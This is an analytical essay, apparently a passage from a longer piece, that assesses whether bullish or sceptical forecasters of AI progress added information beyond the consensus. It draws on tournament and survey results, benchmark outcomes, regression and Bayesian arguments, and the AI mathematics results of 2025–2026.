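The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that encouraged participants to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Participants with private evidence therefore had a reason to share it, and the median forecast may already have reflected some of what the outliers knew by the time forecasting closed.

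By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Three of these concerned language-model benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects), and QuALITY (comprehension of long passages). Models did much better on all three than most participants had expected. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual result, as reported by the Forecasting Research Institute.

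| Benchmark | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |

The experts expected faster AI progress than the superforecasters did. Multiplying the ratios for the three benchmarks makes the results 17 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters', but only if the benchmarks are independent. Improvements in the same language models raised all three scores, so the combined evidence may be little stronger than that from one question with a ratio of 2 or 3.

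Experts also expected more progress in climate technology than superforecasters did, and their forecasts there were less accurate. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million.

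Moving the superforecasters' forecasts towards the experts' would therefore have made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The climate experts and the AI experts were different people, but both groups may have been optimistic about technology in their own field, and in AI that optimism happened to be right. An analyst who looked only at the AI questions couldn't tell this optimism from real knowledge. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

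The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. If individual scores were normally distributed, a forecaster one standard deviation above the average would beat about 84% of the others. A contrarian who outscores most of a panel may therefore still be less accurate than the panel's median forecast.

Individual participants also failed to beat two mechanical rules, a no-change forecast and trend extrapolation. The medians did not beat trend extrapolation either, and there was only weak evidence that they did slightly better than the no-change rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly. Neither was true of the AI benchmarks, where a no-change forecast would have been badly wrong. The success of the no-change rule across 38 mixed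 questions therefore doesn't support AI sceptics.

Participants' accuracy in forecasting the next three years also had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risks to humanity by the end of the century. Those with extreme estimates were not noticeably more or less accurate than the others.

### AI Digest's survey about 2025

AI Digest's respondents were much more bullish than the XPT's participants. The AI Digest survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and every question was optional (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). OpenAI announced its o3 model partway through, so only some of the 421 respondents knew about a large jump in scores when they answered.

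Five questions asked for the best benchmark score at the end of 2025. RE-Bench consists of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and a strong human solution gets 1. SWE-bench Verified uses real software issues, Cybench uses cybersecurity competition tasks, OSWorld tests computer use, and FrontierMath contains very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI gives these results:

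| Benchmark | Best score before o3 | After o3 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median was close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high on SWE-bench, and too low on Cybench and OSWorld. If a RE-Bench score of 1 counts as 100 points, the median missed by an average of 8.7 points. A forecast that scores would stay where they were after o3 would have missed by 34.6.

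On average, the outcomes were 5.8 points above the median forecasts. But the errors varied so much that a *t*-test gives a p-value of about 0.29, so the five benchmarks provide no good evidence that the consensus was biased. A forecaster always slightly above the median would have done better than it on Cybench and OSWorld and worse on SWE-bench, and one slightly below it would have had the opposite results.

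A contrarian would have been most useful on Cybench. Based on the reasons a few dozen respondents gave, Epoch AI suggests that the forecasts missed by so much because some people didn't extrapolate the existing trend and others expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores that might suggest their models were dangerous. Knowing what the companies planned to publish would have given a forecaster question-specific information, but a forecaster could also have done better by extrapolating the trend, using only information that other respondents could have found.

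On SWE-bench, some respondents argued that scores usually rise quickly to a benchmark's ceiling once they pass the halfway point, which would have supported a forecast of about 90%. In Epoch AI's own tests, the models together had solved 87% of the problems, but no single model had solved that many. Here a sceptic needed to see that progress might stop short of the ceiling.

Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. About 87% of these ranges contained the true score on RE-Bench and SWE-bench, but only 70% did on Cybench and 58% on the AI companies' revenue. Someone who agreed with the median on revenue but gave a much wider range would have added useful information that a regression on point forecasts would not measure.

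The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its own models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. The median's average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. A bull who said 80% to all three would have scored 0.04. However, the questions are too closely related for that score to show much about the bull's knowledge, because one company's assessment of its own models decided every answer.

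### Short timelines against long timelines

Epoch AI also compared respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. This is the closest existing test of whether people with short timelines know more about AI progress than other forecasters. On the benchmark questions, where a higher score is better, the short-timeline group averaged −0.014 and the long-timeline group +0.059. The gap was tiny compared with the range of individual scores on the survey's leaderboard, about −6 to 2, and it was not statistically significant (*t*-test, p = 0.39).

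The p-value implies a standard error of about 0.085, so the true difference could plausibly range from 0.09 in favour of the short-timeline group to 0.24 in favour of the long-timeline group. Even this range is probably too narrow, because the test treats respondents as independent although they all forecast the same five outcomes. Adding thousands of respondents would show more reliably which group did better in 2025, but would hardly help to predict which would do better in another year.

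The comparison also doesn't measure what either group adds to the consensus. In the Bates-Granger formula, two unbiased forecasts with equally large errors each get a weight of one half, however highly correlated their errors are, unless the forecasts are identical. Equal accuracy would therefore be evidence that neither forecast encompasses the other. But combining them might help very little. If their errors had a correlation of 0.9, averaging the forecasts would reduce the error variance by only 5%.

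Even that conclusion requires a single forecast from each group, such as its median. Epoch AI instead compared the average individual score in each group, which also depends on how much the group's members disagree. A group with a good median but widely scattered forecasts could have the same average score as a group whose forecasts cluster around a mediocre median.

The groups also fit the definition of a contrarian poorly. About half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030, so the short-timeline group made up about half of the consensus. Respondents were also grouped by their beliefs about HLMI, not by their forecasts for the five benchmarks. Those with short timelines tended to forecast higher scores, but Epoch AI points out that someone could expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still think HLMI is far away, because benchmarks may be a poor guide to it. Epoch AI describes this as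 a crucial difference between Lifland and Erdil.

An encompassing test would compare the consensus errors with the gaps between the short-timeline group's median forecast and the whole survey's. The survey has hundreds of forecasters but provides only five benchmark observations for this test.

Some prominent forecasters who expect rapid AI progress ranked highly. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists three of its staff who took part and agreed to be named. Jonas Vollmer came 10th out of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. Relative to other respondents, they gained most on Cybench, where progress was faster than the median forecast, and on public concern about AI, which grew more slowly than forecast, so raising every forecast would not have been enough to get both right. Their worst results came from expecting too much progress on SWE-bench or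 RE-Bench.

If ranks were random and independent, three named people would all finish in the top tenth about once in a thousand times. But colleagues who share a view of AI aren't independent, and staff who kept their names private don't appear in the list. The high ranks are also surprising given the organisation's best-known scenario, *AI 2027*. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that quantitative progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. But the scenario described a single most likely course of events, so its authors could give slower median forecasts in a survey without contradicting it.

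### LEAP's forecasts for 2026

LEAP's panel expected much less progress than AI Digest's respondents, and AI systems passed several of the panel's forecasts early. Benjamin Todd, whose essay on underestimated AI progress appeared in the first section, joined the panel in August 2025 and has published his own forecasts. He is the table's example of a bullish LEAP panelist. The outcomes come from Todd and the Forecasting Research Institute.

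| Question about 2026 | Panel | Todd | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Most members below Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | 14% (median expert) | 23% | At least 33% by December 2025 |
| METR 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours (median expert) | 6 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

LiveCodeBench Pro contains difficult programming problems. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, counted in human working time. LEAP's question used an 80% success rate.

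On the two benchmarks where the results had already passed every forecast in the table, Todd was more bullish than the panel, but his forecasts were still much too low. On LiveCodeBench Pro, his forecast was 9 points above the expert median, and the result was at least 19 points above the median. The best weight on Todd for that question would have been more than 2, which means moving beyond his forecast. This is weak evidence of question-specific knowledge, because any forecast more bullish than the panel's would have helped. Todd thinks his forecast of $225 billion for AI revenue at the end of 2026 is the one that might prove too high, so even in this record, being more bullish isn't always right.

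The time-horizon forecasts were closer. Superforecasters expected a horizon of 3.5 hours by the end of 2026, and the general public expected 3 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the best measured horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Some respondents may have seen this result before answering. In October, Todd thought his forecast of 6 hours was on track.

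### Why the LiveCodeBench figures differ

The Forecasting Research Institute reports a LiveCodeBench Pro score of 33% from late 2025, while Todd reports 53% from the same period. The 33% score is for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on problems from the third quarter of 2025. LiveCodeBench Pro changes its problems over time, and Todd doesn't specify which set the 53% score comes from. Both scores could be correct if they describe different problem sets or different models.

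A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's article points out that the hard section had only 15 problems, so each was worth 6.7 percentage points. GPT-5.2 solved five, or 33%. Todd's figure of 53% could also come from a set of 15, with eight solved. A standard 95% confidence interval for the model's underlying success rate, based on its five successes, runs from about 15% to 58% and includes both figures.

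The same reader notes that, when LEAP asked the question, the top four models had each solved one problem, and had solved three different problems between them. GPT-5.2's five problems were five times the best individual score but only two more than the earlier models had solved together. A forecaster who considered the models collectively would have seen a smaller jump than one who looked at the leaderboard.

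Small problem sets are more of a problem because LEAP's question records the best score. If several models each try several sets of 15 problems, the highest score will tend to be a lucky one. A bull who knows this can benefit from it without expecting AI itself to improve quickly. Still, the median expert's forecast of 14% and Todd's of 23% were both well too low, whether the result is taken as 33% or 53%.

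The median expert didn't expect a score of 33% until the end of 2030, but GPT-5.2 reached it soon after the survey closed on 20 December 2025. A quarter of superforecasters had expected at least 60% by 2030. The panel's higher forecasts were therefore much closer to the pace of progress than the median, though 60% may also prove too low.

The upper quartile is a useful test case because an analyst can define it before any question resolves. It is always above the median, like Carla in the earlier example, but it is farther above when the panel disagrees more. If the panel tends to underestimate progress most on the questions where it disagrees most, the upper quartile contains some question-specific information. A fair test would also check whether the lower quartile helps on questions where progress is slower than the median forecast.

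The Forecasting Research Institute plans to identify the panel members who did best on questions like this one and examine their views on other topics. Only their forecasts on new questions can show whether their success came from more than luck or a general expectation of fast progress.

### Typical in one panel, contrarian in another

Whether a forecast counts as bullish or sceptical depends on the consensus it is compared with. Todd expected a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was more bullish than most of LEAP's panel. His forecast was sceptical compared with the AI Digest survey, whose median respondent expected 40% by the end of 2025.

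A forecast of 40% for the end of 2025 would have added nothing to AI Digest's median, but it would have been bullish in LEAP and would probably have improved LEAP's consensus.

The difference also suggests that combining forecasts from different groups could be an easy substitute for finding good contrarians. An analyst with LEAP's forecasts could have combined them with the median from AI Digest's survey, which was already public. A bull who merely repeated the views of AI Digest's respondents would add information to LEAP but not to a combination of the two medians. The same applies to a sceptic who brought LEAP's views to AI Digest's survey, where a more sceptical forecast would have helped on SWE-bench.

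Epoch AI thinks that AI Digest's respondents were probably more bullish about near-term AI than almost anyone else. This seems to have helped them forecast benchmark results in 2025, but it didn't help them predict which of AI's effects would arrive quickly, since they underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern.

### Adding a trend line

A bull can improve a cautious consensus just by assuming that recent progress will continue. To find out whether the bull knows anything else, an analyst can add trend extrapolation to the encompassing regression:

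*y* − *c* = α + λ(*o* − *c*) + τ(*t* − *c*) + ε

Here *t* is the trend forecast and τ is its weight. The coefficient λ now measures what the outlier adds to a combination of the consensus and the trend.

Suppose the consensus error has a correlation of 0.5 with the bull's gap from the consensus and 0.6 with the trend's gap, and the two gaps have a correlation of 0.8 with each other. With all the variables in units of their standard deviations, the bull's coefficient is 0.5 without the trend. With the trend included, it becomes:

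(0.5 − 0.6 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0.06

Almost all the information the bullish forecaster seemed to add was already in the trend. Sceptical forecasts can likewise turn out to add little if a slow trend line would have made the same ones.

But more than one trend line is possible, and choosing the right one can take knowledge. The table extends FrontierMath's progress during 2025 by another year. In the last column, the log-odds of a correct answer increase by the same amount each year, so the forecast can't exceed 100%.

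| Starting score for 2025 | End-2026 forecast from a straight line | End-2026 forecast from log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, before o3 | 79% | 96% |
| 24%, after o3 | 57% | 60% |

AI reached 94% by September 2026. The log-odds line that starts before o3 would have come close, but one that starts a few weeks later would have been far too low. The 24% figure for o3 comes from OpenAI, while Epoch AI's highest measurement was about 18.7%. A line starting from that score gives 67%. A forecaster who knew in advance which line to use would have had valuable information, even if they called their method trend extrapolation.

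Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether AI progress would stay on the faster trend that began in 2024 or return to the older one, so he often forecast a point halfway between them. He also came to see that an increase from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes.

The disagreement over METR's time horizon has the same structure. The median expert's forecast of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 implies that the horizon will double about every seven months from its April level, while Todd's forecast of 6 hours implies a doubling about every four months. They differ mainly in which growth rate they extrapolate, so a bullish forecaster could score well by choosing the faster rate, but the result wouldn't show whether there was a deeper reason for that choice.

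Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, made forecasts in January 2026 that were more bullish than LEAP's but close to trend. On Planned Obsolescence, she reported that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks, was 154 and had recently grown by 15.5 points a year. Her median for the end of 2026 was 169, almost exactly what the trend implied. She estimated that this corresponded to a FrontierMath score of about 85%, but lowered her forecast to perhaps 80% because progress might slow near the ceiling.

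Cotra's forecast was much closer to the September result of 94% than Todd's forecast of 32%, but she had several more months of information. Comparing her forecast with what LEAP's members knew in 2025 would exaggerate her advantage. Once the regression includes the index's trend, her forecast adds little except the decision to lower the FrontierMath score, which was a change in the wrong direction.

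Many of AI Digest's respondents underestimated revenue because they assumed that it would follow the trend and double or triple in a year. Their forecasts were also low partly because the starting figure of $4.7 billion used an OpenAI number from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the correct figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Tripling that gives $19.2 billion, still far below the actual $30.4 billion. Revenue grew almost fivefold, so a bullish forecast that it would quadruple would have been more accurate than the trend but still too low.

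### Cotra's five benchmark forecasts

Cotra came third among the 421 respondents to AI Digest's survey, so her 2025 forecasts are worth checking for information that the median missed. Her rank alone doesn't show that she was more skilled than the others, because someone would have come third even if all the respondents were equally skilled.

Cotra registered her forecasts on 13 December 2024, about a week before OpenAI announced o3. She overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, where o3 soon raised the best score from about 2% to 24%. The survey median includes people who answered after the announcement. Epoch AI reports that the median FrontierMath forecast was around 30% below the final score before o3 was announced and around 10% above it afterwards. A fair test would therefore compare Cotra only with people who also answered before the announcement.

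The consensus was furthest off on revenue, where the median forecast was $16 billion and Cotra's was about $17 billion. Replacing the median with her forecast would have removed only about 7% of the error.

A made-up forecaster, Eva, shows how the encompassing regression would treat a record like Cotra's on the five benchmarks. Eva's forecasts follow the same broad pattern as Cotra's, too high on every benchmark except FrontierMath. The outcomes and medians are real, and a RE-Bench score of 1 again counts as 100 points.

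| Benchmark | Outcome minus median | Eva minus median |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | +3.0 | +15 |
| SWE-bench Verified | −7.1 | +2 |
| Cybench | +20.0 | +23 |
| OSWorld | +12.6 | +20 |
| FrontierMath | +0.7 | −15 |

The regression gives:

*y* − *c* = 1.5 + 0.48(*o* − *c*) + ε

Taken at face value, the estimate of λ implies that a reader should move almost halfway from the median to Eva's forecast. Eva is also slightly more accurate than the median, with a mean squared error of 107 against 124. But the standard error of λ is 0.28, and with five questions and two estimated coefficients, an estimate has to be 3.18 standard errors from zero to be significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.40 to 1.36, so the data are compatible with ignoring Eva, replacing the median with her forecasts, or adjusting the median away from them.

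The estimate also depends heavily on individual questions. λ falls to 0.30 without Cybench and rises to 1.22 without FrontierMath, because Eva's FrontierMath forecast was far below a median that was almost exactly right. In Cotra's case, answering a week before o3 could entirely explain a gap on FrontierMath.

With five questions, the correlation between a forecaster's gaps and the consensus errors must be at least 0.88 to be significant. If all 421 respondents had answered every question and none had information to add, about ten would still show a positive correlation that strong by chance. Adding a trend line to the regression would raise the significance threshold for λ from 3.18 standard errors to 4.30.

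If Eva's true weight were 0.48, an analyst would need about 15 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting it. Three surveys like AI Digest's would provide that many, but only if the benchmarks within each survey didn't share a trend. Smaller weights would require many more questions.

Most of Cotra's 2025 benchmark forecasts were too high, but her software forecasts for 2026 already seem too low. In January 2026, the longest software task that a model could complete with a 50% success rate was just under five hours, and she forecast 24 hours by the end of the year. A month later, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she wrote that her software forecasts already felt "much too conservative". A reader who had lowered the new forecasts to correct for the 2025 errors would have made them worse.

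## Forecasts of AI in mathematics: a turning point that most forecasters missed

Progress in mathematics has been the sharpest turning point for AI forecasters so far. AI systems reached gold-medal level in a school competition in July 2025, solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics in September 2026, and proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Few forecasters had thought the gold-medal result likely by that date, and almost none expected the other two so soon.

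### Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets school students six problems a year. In early 2022, AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky published probabilities that an AI would win gold at one of the four contests from 2022 to 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave 8% and recorded Yudkowsky's forecast as 16%.

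Christiano had started below 4%. He doubled the figure after looking up old problems and medal thresholds, because four correct solutions are sometimes enough for gold and a computer can solve some problems by brute force. Four contests also gave AI four chances to get an easy set of problems. He kept his probability that an AI would solve the hardest problem below 4%. Christiano said Yudkowsky spent less time refining his number.

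| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Probability of gold by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | 2.3% |
| Christiano | Early 2022 | 8% |
| XPT domain experts | 2022 | 8.6% |
| Yudkowsky | Early 2022 | 16% |
| Manifold, a play-money prediction market | Early 2022 | 40–58% |

Yudkowsky's forecast was higher than those of the tournament's participants but lower than Manifold's. The Manifold price was weak evidence of a consensus, because one reader moved it from 58% to 40% with their own bets, and others pointed out that few traders want to lock up their money for years. Christiano guessed that most AI academics would side with him, while one commenter thought that most people working in deep learning would give a probability above 16%. This made Christiano uneasy, because he would have preferred Yudkowsky's position to be the more contrarian one.

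By the summer of 2025, an AI winning gold at the IMO no longer seemed unlikely. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* points out that Google's AlphaProof had solved four of the six problems in 2024. Manifold's price reached 93% after OpenAI announced its result in July 2025. Someone who forecast gold in spring 2025 was mostly following the news, so the forecasts from 2022 are a better test of foresight.

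### How far one result should move a reader

Suppose a reader wants to know which of two forecasters to trust. Bayes' rule gives the answer in odds:

new odds = old odds × (probability A gave the outcome / probability B gave the outcome)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is 16/8, or 2, in favour of Yudkowsky over Christiano. A reader who trusted them equally beforehand should now give Yudkowsky's forecast a weight of two thirds. A reader who thought Christiano was nine times as likely as Yudkowsky to be the better forecaster should still favour Christiano, by 4.5 to 1.

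Christiano described the factor of 2 as one "bit" of credit, since log₂ 2 = 1. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92/84, or 1.1, in Christiano's favour, which is about an eighth of a bit. Yudkowsky therefore stood to gain much more than he could lose, which is fair because by his own forecast he would probably lose. Forecasts of 67% and 33% would also have given a ratio of 2 if an AI won gold, but they would have given the same ratio in the other direction if none did. Christiano asked Yudkowsky to publish a higher number in advance if he wanted more credit for a win.

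The same calculation favours the tournament's experts over its superforecasters by 3.7 to 1. It also favours Manifold's 40% over Yudkowsky's 16% by 2.5 to 1, so anyone who rated Yudkowsky above Christiano because of the result should have rated the market higher still.

One reader thought a factor of 2 was far too much and would have multiplied Yudkowsky's weight by only 1.05 (about 0.07 bits), partly because neither man seemed to have put much work into the question. Christiano largely agreed. The calculation is only right if each number is exactly what the forecaster believes, which isn't true of numbers that people produce quickly.

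The ratio also compares the two forecasters' probabilities, not the theories behind them. Christiano and Yudkowsky had been arguing about whether AI would advance smoothly or in jumps. If a theory of jumps implies a 12% chance of gold and a theory of smooth progress implies 10%, gold is only 1.2 times as likely under the theory of jumps, whatever numbers the theories' best-known supporters published. When the result arrived, one reader of the bet had lost track of which models had led the two to disagree.

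### When AI would solve a famous open problem

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven unsolved problems and offered $1 million for a solution to each. Before 2026, mathematicians had solved only one of these Millennium Prize Problems, the Poincaré conjecture.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (ESPAI) | December 2024 | AI solves a problem of this kind | Median about 2054 |
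| Metaculus | January 2025 | AI solves one independently and a journal publishes it | Median December 2033 |
| LEAP experts | August–September 2025 | AI solves one or substantially helps | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |

The first row comes from AI Impacts' Expert Survey on Progress in AI, as Todd reports it. The median forecast of 2054 looks 28 years too late, but it is compatible with researchers seeing some chance of an early solution. If the chance were the same every year, it would be about 2.3% a year, or 4% in total by September 2026.

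LEAP asked whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics" by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) counts the answer as yes only if the Clay Institute credibly reports a solution. If humans found the solution with AI's help, most of a panel of five specialists must also agree that the AI-assisted part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI".

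In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public gave broadly similar answers. The median probability for 2030 was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters, but a quarter of the experts gave at least 50% and another quarter gave 10% or less. A straight line between the medians for 2030 and 2040 reaches 50% around 2037 or 2038, well before the 2054 date from the researchers' survey. LEAP's question was easier to satisfy, and its panel already knew about the Olympiad gold.

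Panelists with low forecasts didn't think the gold medal was strong evidence of research ability. One mathematician wrote that Olympiad students have an afternoon to apply known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Todd gave a similar reason for his forecast of 7% by December 2027. He expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights, and didn't expect AI to master the FrontierMath benchmark so quickly. He was more bullish than most of LEAP's panel on benchmarks, but slightly more sceptical than its median expert on this question.

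The median forecast for Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) moved the wrong way, from December 2033 in January 2025 to August 2035 in August 2025, just after the Olympiad gold. In June 2026 it was December 2035. Fewer than 20 people had answered, so one or two new forecasts could explain the change. On a related question, isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020), 230 forecasters gave a 38% chance in November 2025 that it would be, so many took the possibility seriously even if they expected to wait for it.

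### Navier–Stokes and Riemann

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Millennium problem is whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gave a proof that it need not. A fluid at rest, pushed by a smooth force, can develop speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Another OpenAI model took 17 more hours to write and verify it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

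The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's model Claude had tried and failed to prove it, but had improved a long-standing bound on a related quantity. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution. By 19 October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) had reported an AI proof of a weaker version.

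On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checkers.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the median Metaculus forecast for a proof was in the 2040s as recently as July and about 2035 just before the announcement. Mowshowitz thinks forecasters' real expectation was somewhat earlier, though still well after 2026, because many people on the site don't keep their forecasts up to date. A contrarian could have improved on the median forecast just by using October's news.

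Mowshowitz also describes a case in which someone asked Claude how likely a proof was within 40 days. Claude answered 0.05% and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Its largest mistake was to ignore the possibility that the person was asking because a proof already existed.

### How the prize rules could reward the sceptics

LEAP's forecasts for 2027 could still score well. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helps to run the panel, explains that the Clay Institute won't recognise a solution until at least two years after a qualifying outlet publishes it, and that mathematicians must also generally accept it. A proof from September 2026 therefore can't qualify before September 2028. LEAP's question requires a credible report from the institute, which might conceivably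 come before formal recognition, but Mayland treated the two-year rule as decisive and gave 2% for 2027.

If he is right about the rules, the 2027 question will resolve as no, even though AI solved the problem more than a year before the deadline. Mayland's Brier score would then be 0.0004, Todd's 7% would score 0.005 and the median expert's 10% would score 0.01. The most bullish tenth of experts, who gave at least 44.5%, would come last with 0.2 or worse, even though they may have understood AI best. Todd calls his own 7% "woefully off", but under these rules a lower forecast would score better.

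Mayland was more sceptical than the panel's median forecast about 2027 but more bullish about the later dates, giving 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. If the Clay Institute recognises the proof by the end of 2030, the result will favour his 40% over the median of 20.4% by 2 to 1. Recognition of the Poincaré conjecture's proof took more than seven years. A similar delay here would favour the median by 1.3 to 1, although AI's mathematical ability would be the same in both cases.

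### Many successes from one advance

Multiplying likelihood ratios across successes is valid only if each success was new information to both forecasters after they had seen the earlier ones. If that condition holds, and Yudkowsky's forecast beat Christiano's by 2 to 1 on the Olympiad, five such successes would give odds of 32 to 1 and make an undecided reader 97% confident in the more bullish forecaster.

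Suppose a bull gives a 20% chance to a general breakthrough in AI mathematics and a sceptic gives 10%. Both think that with a breakthrough AI would have an 80% chance of solving each of five famous problems, and that without one it would solve none. Their forecasts for any single problem are therefore 16% and 8%. When AI solves the first, the ratio of the bull's forecast to the sceptic's is 2. Both now know that the breakthrough has happened, so both give 80% to the second problem, and its solution doesn't favour either of them. For all five, the bull's probability is 0.2 × 0.8⁵ and the sceptic's is 0.1 × 0.8⁵, so the ratio is still 2.

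Later successes would matter if the two disagreed about what a breakthrough leads to. Someone who accepted the Olympiad result but thought that research needed a different kind of ability did make a separate prediction, and Navier–Stokes counted against it. But 2026's results were closely connected to one another:

- OpenAI ran the same internal model on every open Millennium problem. After its agents solved a simpler question about fluids without viscosity, OpenAI moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution.
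- OpenAI began the work after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had fallen. It later traced them to work by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster on a related fluid problem.
- Alpöge's timeline for the Riemann proof starts with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October.
- OpenAI released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt, as Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes. An analyst who counted these as 377 tests would be counting one model's abilities 377 times.

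Yudkowsky argues that the Riemann hypothesis deserves special weight because people had named it in advance as a warning sign, whereas a sceptic could say of earlier results that AI was solving whichever famous problems turned out to be easy. Naming the problem in advance answers the objection that successes were selected afterwards, but it doesn't make the proof independent of the results that led to it.

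Forecasters may also have inferred too much from the proof. In the week after the announcement, the market price for someone resolving P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. Mowshowitz called the move an overreaction, though he also thought that 5% had been too low. If the problem is still open when 2028 begins, a sceptic who stayed at 5% will have given the correct outcome 1.9 times the probability that a 50% market did, but if it has been resolved, only a tenth of the market's probability.

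### Dates, mechanisms and other predictions

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, came closest to giving both a date and a mechanism. In January 2025 he said that DeepMind, working with mathematicians, was close to solving a Millennium problem and might do so within a year or a year and a half. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. OpenAI solved it about two months after that period ended. The timing of the forecast was impressively close for a problem that had been open for some 90 years, but OpenAI's success doesn't show that Hassabis was right about DeepMind's own method.

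Hassabis's statement was public when LEAP's panel answered. High forecasters often cited it, while low forecasters mostly ignored it or dismissed it as corporate talk. One expert instead cited the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. Mayland called Hassabis's statement the biggest influence on his forecast and was surprised that others hadn't given it more weight. The high forecasters seem to have contributed by using public information that other forecasters neglected, but this depended on knowing which executive to believe.

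High forecasters also gave technical reasons. They expected better language models, combined with human collaborators and proof-checkers such as Lean, to be enough, and they thought mathematics suited AI because a computer can verify the answers. Low forecasters often expected AI to need an entirely new architecture. Alpöge's work with Claude closely resembles what the high forecasters described. The Navier–Stokes proof resembles it less closely, because the humans' role was mainly to choose the problems, prompt the agents and pass ideas between groups, and OpenAI did not describe the new model's architecture in its account.

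Mayland's other forecasts suggest that he does not always expect rapid progress. He predicted that self-driving cars would provide 2.2% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027, compared with the experts' median of 7.3%, because he expected regulation and manufacturing to slow their rollout. If both of his departures from the consensus prove right, he could not have achieved the same record by raising every forecast above the consensus.

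Eric Schmidt's case is more mixed. Todd credits him with foreseeing the mathematical results in July 2025, in the forecast that Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy". In *Eric Schmidt, CEO of Relativity Space*, a transcript from April 2025, Schmidt predicted that within a year AI would match the best graduate students in mathematics and AI programmers would replace the vast majority of human ones.

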